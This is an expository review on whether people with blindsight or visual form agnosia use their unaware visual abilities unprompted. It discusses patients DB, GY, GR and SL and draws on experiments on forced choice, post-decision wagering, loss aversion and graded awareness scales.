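# Whether people with blindsight or visual form agnosia can use their unaware abilities without being prompted

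## Blindsight, visual form agnosia and what counts as a prompt

Some people with damage to the visual parts of the brain respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. For example, a man with blindsight looks straight ahead while a line appears on his blind side. He reports seeing nothing, but when an experimenter asks him to guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal, he is right far more often over many trials than chance would predict. People with visual form agnosia see light, colour and texture but cannot say what shape an object is. Even so, their hand may open to the right width when they reach for it.

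Psychologists and philosophers often add that patients use these abilities only when somebody else asks them to. On this view, the patient has the information in some sense but never uses it for his own purposes. Several theories of consciousness rely on this claim because it would give awareness a function. The claim is also hard to establish, since it concerns what people fail to do when no experimenter is asking.

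### The two conditions and their anatomy

Most signals from the eyes pass through the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. Each side of V1 handles the opposite half of the scene, so a person who loses V1 on one side goes blind in the opposite half of the scene, with either eye. Clinicians call this hemianopia, and the region where the patient reports seeing nothing is his blind field. Blindsight is the ability to respond to stimuli in the blind field more accurately than chance while reporting not seeing them. In type 1, the patient reports no awareness of any kind. In type 2, he senses that something happened but denies that the sensation was visual.

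Residual vision of this sort needs one of the several routes from the eye that avoid V1. In *Blindsight revisited*, Weiskrantz (1996) reported that the retina projects to ten places in the brain, and that the pathways outside the main one to V1 hold five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve. Some of these pathways lead to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to steer the eyes, and from there through the thalamus to the cortex. Some cells in the thalamic relay also survive the loss of V1 and project directly to visual areas beyond it. Damage that spreads past V1 can destroy those areas too, which is probably the main reason only a minority of patients with V1 damage show blindsight when tested.

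In visual form agnosia, the damage is typically in areas that receive V1's output, and V1 keeps much of its function. The patient is not blind and can name the colour of a cup or tell metal from wood by its sheen, but cannot recognise or report shape, size or orientation by sight. The best-known patient, a woman called DF, can use an object's shape to guide her actions even though she cannot describe it.

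The usual explanation of DF's condition is the two-streams idea, which the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and David Milner developed in the early 1990s. Beyond V1, visual signals follow two main routes. The ventral stream runs down into the temporal lobe and mainly serves recognition, while the dorsal stream runs up into the parietal lobe and mainly serves the control of action, such as turning the wrist to fit a handle. A person with a badly damaged ventral stream and a working dorsal one would then reach accurately for objects but struggle to describe them. Blindsight fits this explanation less well, because saying "X" or "O" to an experimenter is not a movement aimed at anything. This difference matters for prompting because the dorsal stream might guide the hand whenever the patient decides to pick something up, whereas people in ordinary life have no reason to ask themselves "X or O?"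 about a place where they see nothing.

### How blindsight came to light

For most of the twentieth century, neurologists held that a person without V1 saw nothing. Monkeys without V1 did respond to light, and the difference between the species puzzled people. In 1973 Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost tested people as experimenters had long tested animals, by tracking their eye movements instead of relying on what they reported seeing. Weiskrantz (2010) recounts in *Looking back* that they briefly flashed a light at different places in the blind fields of war veterans and asked the men to look towards it. The veterans protested that they had seen no flash, but complied with some encouragement. There was a weak positive correlation between where they looked and where the light had been, out to about 25 degrees from the centre of gaze.

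DB, the patient who made blindsight famous, was born in 1940. When he was 26, a scan revealed a malformation of blood vessels at the back of his right hemisphere. Surgeons removed it in 1973, cutting about six centimetres forward from the rear tip of the brain. The operation relieved his symptoms but made him blind on the left. Michael Sanders, an ophthalmic surgeon at the National Hospital in London, noticed that DB could find an outstretched hand on that side more accurately than his blindness should have allowed. Sanders told the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington, and she told Larry Weiskrantz, who studied vision in monkeys.

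Their first experiment repeated the eye-movement test and gave the same weak result. They then had DB reach for the target with a finger instead. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* (Overgaard and Mogensen, 2014), the position of his finger corresponded very clearly to that of the target, especially for larger lights. The team also showed him either an X or an O, or either a horizontal or a vertical line, and had him say which it was. He chose correctly well above chance, and did better with larger figures. This forced-choice task, in which the person must pick one of a few given answers and guess if necessary, came from animal research, where researchers can't ask the subject what it sees. Weiskrantz hurriedly titled a 1973 talk on these results "Blindsight and Hindsight", and the group published the main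 findings in 1974.

DB had taken his guesses to be completely random, according to Scientific American, and his success astonished him.

### What DB could and could not do

DB could tell an X from an O in his blind field, but when Weiskrantz returned to the question in 1987, he found that DB fell to chance if the two figures had matching line orientations. The simplest explanation is that DB had been detecting the slant of the strokes and probably wasn't seeing shapes. Evidence from other patients also suggests that shape vision in the blind field is poor. In *Blindsight and shape perception* (1998), two people with hemianopia guessed which of six capital letters had flashed on their blind side, and they beat chance, "but not dramatically". The philosopher Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, treats it as settled that blindsight patients lack form and object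 perception.

This limits what anyone should expect of an unprompted patient. In his blind field, he can detect only that something is there, roughly where it is, which way it moves, and how its edges slant. He cannot recognize a glass of water as a glass, so the psychologist Anthony Marcel's much-repeated example of a thirsty patient who does not reach for one is a poor test of whether patients can use their unaware abilities unprompted.

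DB's blindsight was also unusually good. When Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz tested him in his sixties for *Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?* (2007), he was considerably more sensitive to striped patches than ten other patients the same laboratory had examined. His detection of a small patch in the blind field did not differ from chance at 2 and 4 per cent contrast, but he was right 77 per cent of the time at 6 per cent contrast and 92 per cent of the time at 8 per cent. Surprisingly, he needed more contrast to detect the same patch in his good field. There he was right 60 per cent of the time at 8 per cent contrast, which is not reliably above chance, and he needed 12 per cent to detect the patch consistently.

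The extent of DB's field loss over thirty years is less certain than the standard account implies. In 1976 some vision came back in the upper part of his blind field. By 2003 an automated test of the whole field again found complete loss on the left, and Trevethan and her colleagues tested only the lower left quadrant, which had stayed blind throughout. Results from DB's upper field should therefore be reported with the date of testing. *Roots of blindsight*, a chapter on the history of the subject, describes similar recovery in monkeys studied in the 1960s, whose field defects shrank and whose sensitivity improved over months of testing.

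Critics have also long suggested that small islands of surviving V1 could explain blindsight. This has not been ruled out for DB, because nobody has been able to map his lesion carefully. Phillips points out that he has metal clips in his brain. There is stronger evidence against the other early suspicion, that light scatters from the blind side to the seeing side. A light confined to the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, goes undetected, so it cannot be scattering into the seeing field. Yet Weiskrantz reports that blindsight patients detect the same light when it falls on the blind field around that spot.

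### The three parts of a prompt

"Prompting" covers several different kinds of help, and one of DB's trials from the 2007 experiments shows them separately.

Trevethan and colleagues tested DB while he kept his eyes on a black cross. Each trial had two intervals, and in one of them a faint striped patch, two degrees across and at 7 per cent contrast, appeared for two seconds below and to the left of the cross. They had told him that the patch would appear in one interval or the other. He pressed one of two buttons to choose the interval, then another button to report whether he had been aware of anything at all.

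The experimenters supplied **the moment** by deciding when each trial began and when an answer was due, so DB never had to notice for himself that it was time to consult his blind field. They also supplied **the possible answers**, "first" or "second", so he did not have to work out what sort of thing might be there or what question about it he could answer. Finally, they supplied **the instruction to guess**, in this experiment as a rule. No button meant "neither", so DB had to choose even when he was aware of nothing. He was also guaranteed that one of the two answers was right, which is seldom the case outside the laboratory.

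Under these conditions, DB was right on 87 per cent of 30 blind-field trials, but scored only 50 per cent, or chance, in his good field. He also reported awareness on 80 per cent of the blind-field trials, "feeling as if a finger is pointing through the screen", though he denied that it was anything like seeing. This is type 2 blindsight. When the experimenters mixed blind-field and good-field trials at random, 50 of each, he reported no awareness at all and still scored 84 per cent on the blind side, so he did not need the feeling of awareness in order to answer.

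The instruction to guess does more work than it seems to, and signal detection theory shows why. The theory describes a person's performance with two numbers. Sensitivity, written $d'$, measures how well he can tell a signal from background noise: it is the distance between the average signal and the average noise, in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is how strong an impression must be before he says yes, measured from the halfway point between the two averages. Zero is neutral and higher values are more cautious. If the noise is normally distributed and equally spread in both cases, then the share of real signals to which he says yes, $H$, and the share of two-interval trials that he gets right, $P$, are

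$$H = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take an invented patient with $d' = 2$ and a very cautious $c = 2$. Someone asks him, light by light, whether he sees anything. He says yes to about 16 per cent of the lights and otherwise denies that anything is there. Put the same man in a two-interval task and he is right about 92 per cent of the time. The criterion has dropped out of the second formula, because he need only pick the interval with the stronger impression, however weak both seem to him. (Phillips warns that the $\sqrt{2}$ rule does not hold for every stimulus, so the figures are a guide only.)

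An instruction to guess suspends the patient's own standard for how much evidence he needs before acting. At home he gets no such instruction, so the standard still applies. He might fail to respond to a light in his blind field because its signal cannot reach the processes he uses to plan, or because the signal reaches them but he considers it too weak to act on. His behaviour would look the same in either case. Researchers also dispute whether having a cautious standard means that he faintly sees the light.

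Use of the ability is self-initiated when a person uses it for their own goal and nobody else has chosen the moment, supplied the possible answers or told them to respond. Many cases fall between this and fully prompted use. For example, when the surgeon held out a hand to DB, the gesture set the moment and implied a request, but the surgeon didn't list possible answers or tell DB to guess.

### Having the answer and knowing that one can answer

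Suppose an experimenter now shows DB his score, and he learns that he is right in 87 out of 100 trials of this kind. He now has knowledge of the capacity, because he knows that he can respond correctly, even though he learned it from a sheet of paper. He would have access to the content only if the information that the patch came in the first interval were available to him for reasoning, speech and planning.

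DB almost certainly knew that he had a record of success on blind-field trials, but he still didn't think he knew the answer before he guessed. By the time of the 2007 experiments, he had been a research subject for about three decades, and his early successes had surprised him in the 1970s. Yet he told Trevethan and colleagues that the blind-field trials "are no problem, I'm just guessing". He found the good-field trials tiring, because there he expected to see something and strained to see it.

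Seeing the score does let him use his own button presses as evidence about the patch. Before, he could infer nothing about the patch from pressing button 1. Now he knows that his presses are right 87 per cent of the time, so when he presses 1 he can infer that the patch probably came first. This is self-cueing, which means making a movement and inferring the answer from it. A person can start doing it only if they know about the capacity.

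But the score replaces only part of what the experimenter used to supply. It gives DB a reason to trust a guess, which replaces the instruction, but it doesn't indicate when to guess. Walking through a kitchen, he would have to guess about his left side all the time or wait for a sign that a guess was worth making, and a patient who is aware of nothing gets no such sign. Nor could he learn from a score in a two-button task which questions to ask himself about a kitchen. A patient who knows his own record well might therefore never guess unprompted, and this would not show that he is unable to.

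### Do patients start guessing once they know?

The common claim is that people with blindsight or visual form agnosia do not use their unaware abilities without prompting, even after somebody tells them how well they have done. The milder form of this claim has respectable support. Overgaard and Mogensen write that blindsight repeatedly turns out to need cueing and prompting, and that the same patients seem unable to use their weak impressions in everyday life, or even in standard clinical tests, where they appear completely blind. But Overgaard and Mogensen also observe that nearly all blindsight experiments rely on prompting and forced-choice guessing, with nothing else competing for the patient's attention. This weakens the evidence for the claim, because researchers have had few chances to see what patients do unprompted.

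The stronger form of the claim is harder to source. Phillips quotes the statement that "unseen stimuli never spontaneously induce behavior, even after extensive training", which makes an exception for monkeys. He traces the general view to works of theory and review by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2001), Victor Lamme (2006) and Weiskrantz (a 1997 book). A search found no experiment that tested the claim by showing patients their scores and then watching for guesses nobody had requested. The claim may rest on clinical impression. Clinicians who have spent years with these patients are worth listening to, but their impressions don't establish how often anyone looked for such guesses or what the patients stood to gain by making them.

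Patients usually had very little to gain from using these abilities unprompted. Most people with blindsight have half a field of good vision, as Phillips notes, and a small turn of the head shows them whatever was on the blind side. Weiskrantz reports that patients are often uncomfortable when asked to guess about things they cannot see, and that the long sessions tire them. Researchers developed indirect tests, such as measuring the pupil, partly to spare them this. People who dislike guessing in the laboratory and have an easier way to get the same information will not choose to guess in their own time.

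One result partly counts against the claim. Phillips cites an experiment that Petra Stoerig reported in 2010, in which patients detected stimuli in their blind fields above chance and warning cues did not affect their performance. She concluded that a stimulus in a blind field can itself prompt a deliberate response. Her patients seem not to have needed to be told when to respond. But they had come to a laboratory to report lights, so she still supplied the other two parts of the prompt, the possible answers and the reason for giving one. An experiment on fully self-initiated use would have to remove those too. It would also need a patient who knows how accurate his past responses were, cannot just turn his head to look, and wants information that only his blind field can provide.

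## Patient GY: whether accurate guesses guide bets, rules and attention

GY knows that he has blindsight. Phillips describes him as the most extensively studied blindsight patient, and researchers published tests of his vision from 1980 until at least 2011. If other patients don't use their unaware abilities only because they don't know about them, GY should use his. Experimenters have let him bet money on his answers, given him a rule that reversed the correct answer, and placed cues in his blind field that indicated where to attend.

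### GY's injury and the lamp-posts

When GY was eight, a serious traffic accident caused bleeding inside his skull, which led to the loss of almost all of V1 in his left hemisphere. A small part at the rear tip survived. This part serves the centre of gaze, so he can still see up to about three degrees to the right of where he is looking. He reports being blind beyond that on the right, but he can tell which way something is moving there, with almost no errors under some conditions.

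Phillips cites scans that suggest the wiring of GY's brain has reorganised considerably since childhood, so GY may be a poor guide to people like DB, who lost part of V1 as adults.

In a television documentary broadcast in 2001, GY said of his boyhood, "I literally used to walk into lamp-posts". This is a rare report of what a blindsight patient did when nobody was testing him. Lamp-posts are large and he had good reason to avoid them, so his residual vision evidently didn't help him much without prompting at that age. But he didn't yet know he had any. "Used to" also suggests that the collisions stopped, either because he began to use his blind field or because he simply learned to turn his head. Since we can't tell which, we can infer little from the remark about what he does now that he knows about his residual vision.

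### Betting on his own answers

Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey gave GY a financial reason to use whatever he knew about his own accuracy. In their 2007 experiment, he had to say whether a small, faint grating (a patch of stripes) was present on his blind side. He then bet either £1 or 50p on his answer, according to Scientific American's *Put Your Money Where Your Mind Is*. He won the stake if he was correct and lost it if he was wrong. Psychologists call this method post-decision wagering. Persaud (2009) explains in *Post-decision wagering* that the method is attractive because the person only has to understand the bet, so the experimenter never has to ask about "awareness" or "confidence", words that different people understand differently.

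GY was right on 70 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 50 per cent. But Dobbs, Koch and Preuschoff report in *Betting on Consciousness* that he bet high after only 48 per cent of his correct answers. When he was aware of the stimulus, he bet high. Persaud and his colleagues concluded that on the other trials he was unaware that his answers were correct.

The stakes and his accuracy are enough to work out the winnings he gave up. The figures below are for 100 trials with 70 correct answers. The second and third rows show two possibilities because they depend on how often he bet high after a wrong answer.

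| Betting policy | Winnings over 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Always low | £20.00 |
| GY, if he bet high equally often after right and wrong answers | £29.60 |
| GY, if he never bet high after a wrong answer | £36.80 |
| Always high | £40.00 |
| High after every right answer, low after every wrong one | £55.00 |

GY would have earned £40 by always betting high. With the share of high bets he actually made, he would have earned less even if every £1 bet had been on a correct guess. Always betting high requires no awareness of any particular grating, only the belief that he is right more often than wrong. Phillips therefore objects that the task cannot measure awareness, because someone with no insight into individual trials could still bet perfectly.

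The same fact makes the experiment a more interesting test of whether knowing about the capacity is enough. GY seemed to have this knowledge and not act on it, but knowing that he has blindsight doesn't tell him how accurate he is with a grating this faint. Persaud told Scientific American that in tasks of this kind "you're not aware that you're performing well", which could mean either that GY didn't know he was right 70 per cent of the time, or that he knew this but couldn't tell which answers were right. If all he wanted was to win as much money as possible, he should have bet high throughout unless he didn't know the overall figure.

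Healthy volunteers made the same mistake in another part of the study. They memorised strings of letters, then judged whether new strings obeyed the same hidden rules. They classified 81 per cent correctly, but bet high after only 45 per cent of their correct answers and 32 per cent of their wrong ones. Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, observe that anyone with any confidence should choose the higher stake, but they doubt that people grasp this intuitively. GY's apparent lack of awareness may therefore partly reflect a poor betting strategy.

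A third part of the study suggests how to find out. Volunteers drew cards from four decks, two of which paid out on balance. They started choosing the good decks well before they started betting heavily on them. When the experimenters asked them every ten trials what they knew about the game, this delay disappeared. The questions seem to have made people notice that they were doing well. Experimenters could likewise ask GY every ten trials how many he thinks he has got right. If he then began to bet high, he would have had the relevant knowledge all along and needed only a reason to use it.

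### Whether GY was just avoiding losses

Most people dislike losing a pound more than they like winning one. Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher pointed out in 2008 that this alone could produce low bets. Suppose that a loss weighs $\lambda$ times as much as an equal gain, and that the person thinks he is right with probability $p$. Moving from the low stake $L$ to the high stake $H$ puts an extra $H-L$ at risk, so it is worthwhile only if

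$$p\,(H-L) > \lambda\,(1-p)(H-L), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

If losses and gains weigh the same, $\lambda$ is 1 and he should bet high whenever he is more than 50 per cent sure. If losses weigh twice as much, he should bet high only when he is more than 67 per cent sure.

Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, measured how strong the effect is. Thirteen healthy people briefly saw a string of four letters, followed by a pattern that made it hard to read. They said whether it was a word and then bet on their answer. The low stake was always 50p, while the high stake was £1, £2, £5 or £10 depending on the block of trials. Raising the high stake made people less willing to choose it after a correct answer, although they remained just as good at telling words from non-words. Judged by their bets, they would therefore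 have seemed less aware of the letters when the high stake was larger.

Fleming and Dolan estimated $\lambda$ at 2.74 on average, with individuals ranging from 1.94 to 4.53. By the formula above, the average person should bet high only when at least 73 per cent sure, and individual thresholds range from about 66 to 82 per cent. (Their model also treats the value of money as nonlinear, which would raise these thresholds somewhat.) GY was right 70 per cent of the time, so if he was about as averse to losses as the average volunteer, he would have had good reason to bet low even if he had known his score exactly.

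Persaud accepts that bets depend on how a person values money, but replies that experimenters can control for this by comparing the same person under different conditions. GY bet high when he was aware of the stimulus, so he didn't always avoid the larger stake. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because even a loss-averse man will bet high if he is 95 per cent sure, and GY was presumably much surer when he could see the stimulus. A better comparison would hold his accuracy equal in both conditions.

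Colin Clifford and his colleagues raised a different doubt by showing that a signal detection model could reproduce GY's behaviour using the same sensory evidence for his answers and his bets. His betting therefore doesn't prove that some of the evidence was hidden from him. Persaud replies that GY would still have used that evidence profitably when answering and unprofitably when betting, which Persaud finds hard to explain unless GY lacked awareness. But loss aversion explains it quite easily, because a wrong answer cost GY whatever he had staked on it, and he could limit that loss only by betting less.

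Loss aversion doesn't fully explain GY's bets. If he had known his overall accuracy but had no idea which answers were right, he should have made the same bet every time, low or high depending on his threshold. Instead, he bet high on about half the trials. He may have varied his bets for no particular reason, or he may have felt slightly surer on some trials than on others. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010), a reanalysis of *Post-decision wagering*, argues that the original statistical test could not allow for a partial link between accuracy and betting. If there was such a link, GY had some sense of when he was right, but it was too weak to make him bet well.

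Researchers can get around loss aversion by having the person choose whether the payment on each trial depends on his own answer or on a random draw, so that he never has to risk a larger stake. Dienes and Seth compared this method with betting in students learning letter rules. When the students bet sweets on their answers, those who were more averse to risk appeared to have less conscious knowledge. When they could choose a random draw instead, risk aversion made no detectable difference. If a patient who is right 70 per cent of the time is given this choice and still prefers a draw with a 50 per cent chance of winning, he doesn't know how good his guesses are.

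Persaud and other colleagues tested GY again in 2011, this time matching his accuracy on the two sides by showing him weaker stimuli in his good field. GY reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials in the good field and only 3 per cent in the blind field, but he was just as willing to bet on his blind-field answers. This is probably the best evidence that GY's knowledge of the capacity affects what he does.

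GY's bets followed his accuracy less closely on the blind side, so he was worse at telling which answers were right. But Phillips notes that he still seems to have done this better than chance. GY therefore appears to have known that his guesses were generally good, and to have had a weak sense of when a given guess was right.

### Naming the empty quadrant

A person can bet well on a guess without changing it, but using information for his own purposes often requires doing something new with it, such as walking to the side without the obstacle. Persaud and Cowey tested a simple version of this in *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision* (2008). In their exclusion task, a grating appeared in the upper or lower quadrant on one side of GY's visual field, and he had to name the quadrant where it was not. For comparison, he also did the ordinary task of naming the quadrant where it was.

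In his good field, GY followed both instructions, and he became more accurate as the contrast of the grating increased. In his blind field, higher contrast made him worse at exclusion. At high contrast, the exclusion instruction had almost no effect on his answers. He named the grating's actual place on 62 per cent of exclusion trials, compared with 64 per cent when he was supposed to name it. If he had given the opposite of his usual guess, he would have named the actual place on only 36 per cent of exclusion trials.

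Persaud and Cowey concluded that GY could not have processed the grating consciously, because he would then have used the information to follow the rule. They also thought their method avoided the problem of cautious reporting, since nobody asked him whether he saw anything.

Phillips disagrees on both points. He suggests that GY may have followed his own rule of naming the quadrant that gave the stronger impression, as in the ordinary task, unless he actually saw the grating, in which case he named the other one. Azzopardi and Cowey had already found that GY sets a very high standard for saying that he sees something. With this rule, he would therefore hardly ever reverse his answer, and his scores under the two instructions would be nearly the same. By a rough calculation, if GY was always right when sure and reversed his answer only then, being sure on just 2 per cent of trials would be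 enough to lower the figure from 64 to 62.

Phillips's rule fits the numbers, and he reasonably objects to the alternative on the grounds that GY was making slow, voluntary choices. If the information could guide a deliberate choice of quadrant, it isn't obvious why being unconscious should stop it from guiding the opposite choice. Augusto (2011), in *Unconscious knowledge*, lists inflexibility as a feature of unconscious knowledge and reports that performance collapses when experimenters alter the task. But he draws this mainly from studies of how healthy people learn artificial grammars and sequences and control complex systems. GY might show the same inflexibility, though this wouldn't explain what causes it in his case.

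Phillips's rule is also incomplete, because Persaud and Cowey told GY to name the empty quadrant, not to reverse his answer only when he saw the grating. He evidently understood this, because he did it in his good field. When he was unsure on the blind side, he could have noticed which quadrant he was inclined to name and then named the other. Knowing that his guesses were usually right would have given him an excellent reason to do this, and it would have worked whether or not he was conscious of the grating. This is a form of self-cueing that uses an inclination to answer instead of a completed movement.

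On either account of his awareness, then, the result counts against GY routinely cueing himself. It doesn't show that he can't. Perhaps the trick never occurred to him, or decades of experiments in which he had to say where things were had made that answer a habit. An experimenter could test whether he can do it by telling him to make his ordinary guess silently and then name the other quadrant. If he then chose the grating's actual place on about 36 per cent of trials, he had only needed the idea. If the figure stayed above 60 per cent, it would seem that he could use the guess only as his final answer, not as a step towards a different one.

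### Telling GY where to attend

In most blindsight experiments, the experimenters tell the patient roughly what to expect, which can include where it will appear. In 1997, Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Weiskrantz tested how much knowing the location matters. They flashed a black disc, one degree across, three times during one of two 0.6-second intervals, and GY had to say which interval contained the flashes. The disc could appear at various places in his blind field, and in one condition they told him the places beforehand.

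When he had this information, GY was right on 98 per cent of trials with the disc 9 degrees from the centre of gaze and on 97 per cent at 12 degrees. He also reported awareness on 65 and 62 per cent of those trials, and said that he was "seeing a lot". Phillips points out that the same discs went with reports of no awareness in other conditions. (Whether GY was really seeing them is part of the larger dispute about his changing reports.)

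GY had to answer "first" or "second" rather than name a location, so telling him the location was extra help. It told him which part of a large blind area to monitor. Experimenters who give this prompt may get performance and reports that the patient would not produce alone.

GY could sometimes supply this information himself. At a kerb, for example, he would know where the cars come from and could direct his attention there without seeing anything in that direction. Nobody would have to tell him the location each time, but he would still have to think of attending to a place where he expects to see nothing.

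In *Attention without awareness in blindsight* (1999), Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz went on to test whether cues in GY's blind field could tell him where to attend. They gave him cues that indicated where a target was likely to appear in his blind field, and compared his responses to targets in expected and unexpected places. Cues in his blind field directed his attention to the right place there, as did cues he could see in his good field. GY could also use blind-field cues that indicated a place away from the cue itself, whether or not they gave him any feeling that something had happened.

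The cue that pointed elsewhere is especially informative. A sudden flash tends to draw attention to itself, so an advantage at the place of the flash could be a reflex. An advantage somewhere else requires GY's brain to interpret the flash by a rule that holds only in that experiment. If he picked up the rule over the trials, he learned a relation between events that he says he cannot see. If the experimenters explained it to him, he achieved less, but he still applied the rule to a cue in his blind field.

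*A Cue from the Unconscious* cites an experiment by McCormick in which healthy people did a similar task. They could shift their attention from a cue at the edge of vision to the opposite side only when they were aware of the cue, and doing so required overcoming its tendency to attract their attention. The same article mentions preliminary evidence that unseen cues may direct attention when there is no such tendency to overcome. GY's success with a distant location is surprising given McCormick's result, and it would be good to replicate it in more patients. Sanchez-Lopez, Savazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Visuospatial Attention to Unseen Stimuli in Hemianopic Patients*, note that findings still conflict on whether attention and awareness can occur separately.

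The experiment also weakens the explanation that GY made exclusion errors because unconscious information is always inflexible. He used a flash in one place to prepare for a target in another, but in the exclusion task he didn't use a grating in one quadrant to name the other quadrant. This may be because he could direct his attention without deciding what he believed, whereas naming the empty quadrant required him to treat an impression he didn't trust as a fact and draw a conclusion from it.

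*The attention schema theory* offers another way to reconcile the two. It proposes that awareness is a simplified model the brain keeps of its own attention. A person can attend to something without being aware of it, but he controls that attention less well, much as someone with a numb arm can still move it clumsily. GY's use of the cues fits the claim that people can attend without awareness. To test whether they control that attention less well, researchers would have to compare how quickly GY learns a rule about distant locations from cues in his blind field and from equally detectable cues in his good field.

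### What GY could supply for himself

GY's bets in 2011 suggest that he can trust an answer on some basis other than a feeling of seeing, so he can partly do without the instruction to guess. But the experimenters still required an answer before each bet. They never let him ignore the blind field and take a smaller, certain payment, which is closer to the choice he has at home.

GY could also partly guide his own attention, using his general knowledge or a cue in his blind field. But he didn't have to come up with the possible answers, because Kentridge and his colleagues decided that there would be a target and how he should respond to it. They also made the cue reliable enough to be worth following.

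GY did not choose when to respond in any of these experiments. The start of a trial signalled that he should respond, and it also meant that a stimulus was fairly likely. Suppose that GY says "yes" to 70 per cent of the objects present in his blind field and, wrongly, on 30 per cent of the occasions when nothing is there. If something is present half the time, 70 per cent of his "yes" answers are right. But if he checks his blind field as he walks about, and something worth noticing is there on one occasion in twenty, he will say "yes" correctly on 3.5 per cent of occasions and wrongly on 28.5 per cent, so only about 11 per cent of his "yes" answers will be right.

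If GY acted on these impressions in the street, he would repeatedly step around obstacles that weren't there. It could therefore be sensible for him to ignore his blind field there, even if he knew his laboratory score and trusted it completely.

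## Patients GR and SL: whether blindsight is faint conscious sight

If GY and others have faint visual experiences on the blind side but dismiss them, their failure to act unprompted is a kind of caution, and encouragement might overcome it. Encouragement is less likely to help if they experience nothing there.

Most blindsight experiments allow only two answers, seen or not seen, so a patient with a very faint experience has to report it as one or the other. This could matter a lot, because all or most blindsight patients have reported some vague experience of the stimuli, according to Overgaard and Mogensen. Two groups of researchers therefore gave patients more answers to choose from.

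### GR and the four-step scale

GR was 31 when a haemorrhage damaged her left occipital lobe and left her blind in the upper right quarter of her visual field. *Seeing without Seeing?* (Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues, 2008) describes tests done about three weeks into her rehabilitation. The researchers flashed letters at 50 places on a screen and asked her to press a key whenever she noticed one. They found 11 places in the blind quarter where she responded to at most one letter in three.

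They then showed her a triangle, a circle or a square, followed by a pattern that masked it. She said whether she had seen the figure and which of the three it was. On the 33 blind-field trials, she answered "seen" 7 times and named 6 of those figures correctly. She answered "not seen" on the other 26 and named 12 of those correctly, which is 46 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

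Overgaard and colleagues call this blindsight, but the evidence is weak. Someone guessing at random among three figures would get at least 12 out of 26 right about one time in eight.

In the next experiment, GR rated each figure as not seen, a weak glimpse, an almost clear image or a clear image. Healthy volunteers in an earlier study had devised this scale to describe their own experiences. A weak glimpse meant that something was there but the person had no idea what. GR practised with the scale and said that it fitted her experiences better than a yes-or-no answer. Her accuracy now rose with the clarity she reported, in both the blind quarter and her good field.

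When Overgaard and colleagues merged the lower three steps, the results looked almost the same as GR's earlier seen/not seen answers. She had apparently been saying "seen" only when she had a clear image, and counting her glimpses as "not seen".

### SL's glimpses

GR's figures appeared in 11 places and for three different durations, so her "unseen" figures may have been the ones in the worst places. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi raised this objection in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (2016) and designed a larger study to avoid it. Their patient, SL, was a 45-year-old woman whose stroke had destroyed all of her left V1. Scans found no activity there when she looked at visual stimuli, so surviving islands of V1 are unlikely to explain anything she could do.

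Every stimulus appeared in the same part of SL's blind field for 72 milliseconds. Depending on the session, she had to choose between vertical and horizontal stripes, red and green, light and dark grey, or upward and downward movement. In the first experiment, she then said whether she had perceived the feature or guessed. In the second, she rated the clarity of her experience on the four-step scale, which starts at "no experience". The table shows how often she was right. An asterisk marks results reliably above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

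| Feature | "Guessed" (first experiment) | "No experience" (scale) | "Brief glimpse" (scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 57%* | 55% | 53% |
| Colour | 60%* | 50% | 51% |
| Light or dark grey | 61%* | too few trials | 66%* |
| Direction of a grating | 53% | 53% | 48% |
| Direction of a bar | 55%* | 47% | 51% |

When SL had only two answers for describing her experience, she looked like a typical blindsight patient. Using the scale, she beat chance only for light and dark grey, where she nearly always reported at least a glimpse. She was right 77 per cent of the time when she rated the experience "almost clear". Mazzi and colleagues conclude that her ability depended on conscious but degraded vision.

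The grey results fit this conclusion but can't establish it. SL reported some experience on more than 99 per cent of those trials, which left too few to check whether she could guess well without any.

The other features support it even less. If SL's successful guesses had come with glimpses all along, she should have kept succeeding and rated those trials "brief glimpse" instead of "guessed". Instead the successes disappeared. For orientation, the test may have been too small to detect them, since she gave the "no experience" rating on only about 126 trials, and a test of that size would miss a true accuracy of 57 per cent more than half the time. For colour, her overall accuracy fell from 60 to about 51 per cent, which is probably too large a drop to be chance. The second experiment included blank trials and stimuli too hard for healthy people to tell apart, which may have lowered her accuracy,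 and rating her experiences may have distracted her. Because she couldn't tell red from green in this experiment, it can't show what she experienced when she guessed colours successfully in the first.

SL also answered different questions in the two experiments. In the first, she reported whether she had perceived the feature, and in the second, how clear her experience was. A person who notices a flicker but not its colour can truthfully answer "guessed" to the first question and "brief glimpse" to the second. SL's answers for very dark reds and greens on a brighter background fit this. She reported a glimpse on 92 per cent of these trials but was right about the colour no more often than chance.

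The scale did show that SL could tell when something was there. In the orientation session, she reported a glimpse on 60 per cent of trials with the easier stimuli but only about 1 per cent of blank trials. This matters more for unprompted use than her accuracy with stripes, because she could use a glimpse to decide when to turn her head. Yet in the first experiment she said she had perceived the orientation on barely 1 per cent of trials. Those answers alone would have suggested that her blind field gave her nothing to act on.

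### "See" and "aware"

Changing one word in the instructions had a similar effect on GY. Phillips describes how Stoerig and Barth (2001) mapped GY's visual field twice with the same bright white light. When they asked him to press a button if he saw something, he hardly responded on the blind side except near the centre of gaze and along the midline. When they asked him to press if he was aware of something, he responded across large parts of the blind field. Weiskrantz had found the same with another patient, EY, whose field was "practically full" when he was asked about awareness.

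Counts of button presses alone cannot fully explain this difference. GY may have had roughly the same impressions both times but lowered his standard for pressing, or the second instruction may have led him to monitor the blind field more closely and so detect more. Distinguishing these possibilities also requires knowing how often he pressed when no light appeared.

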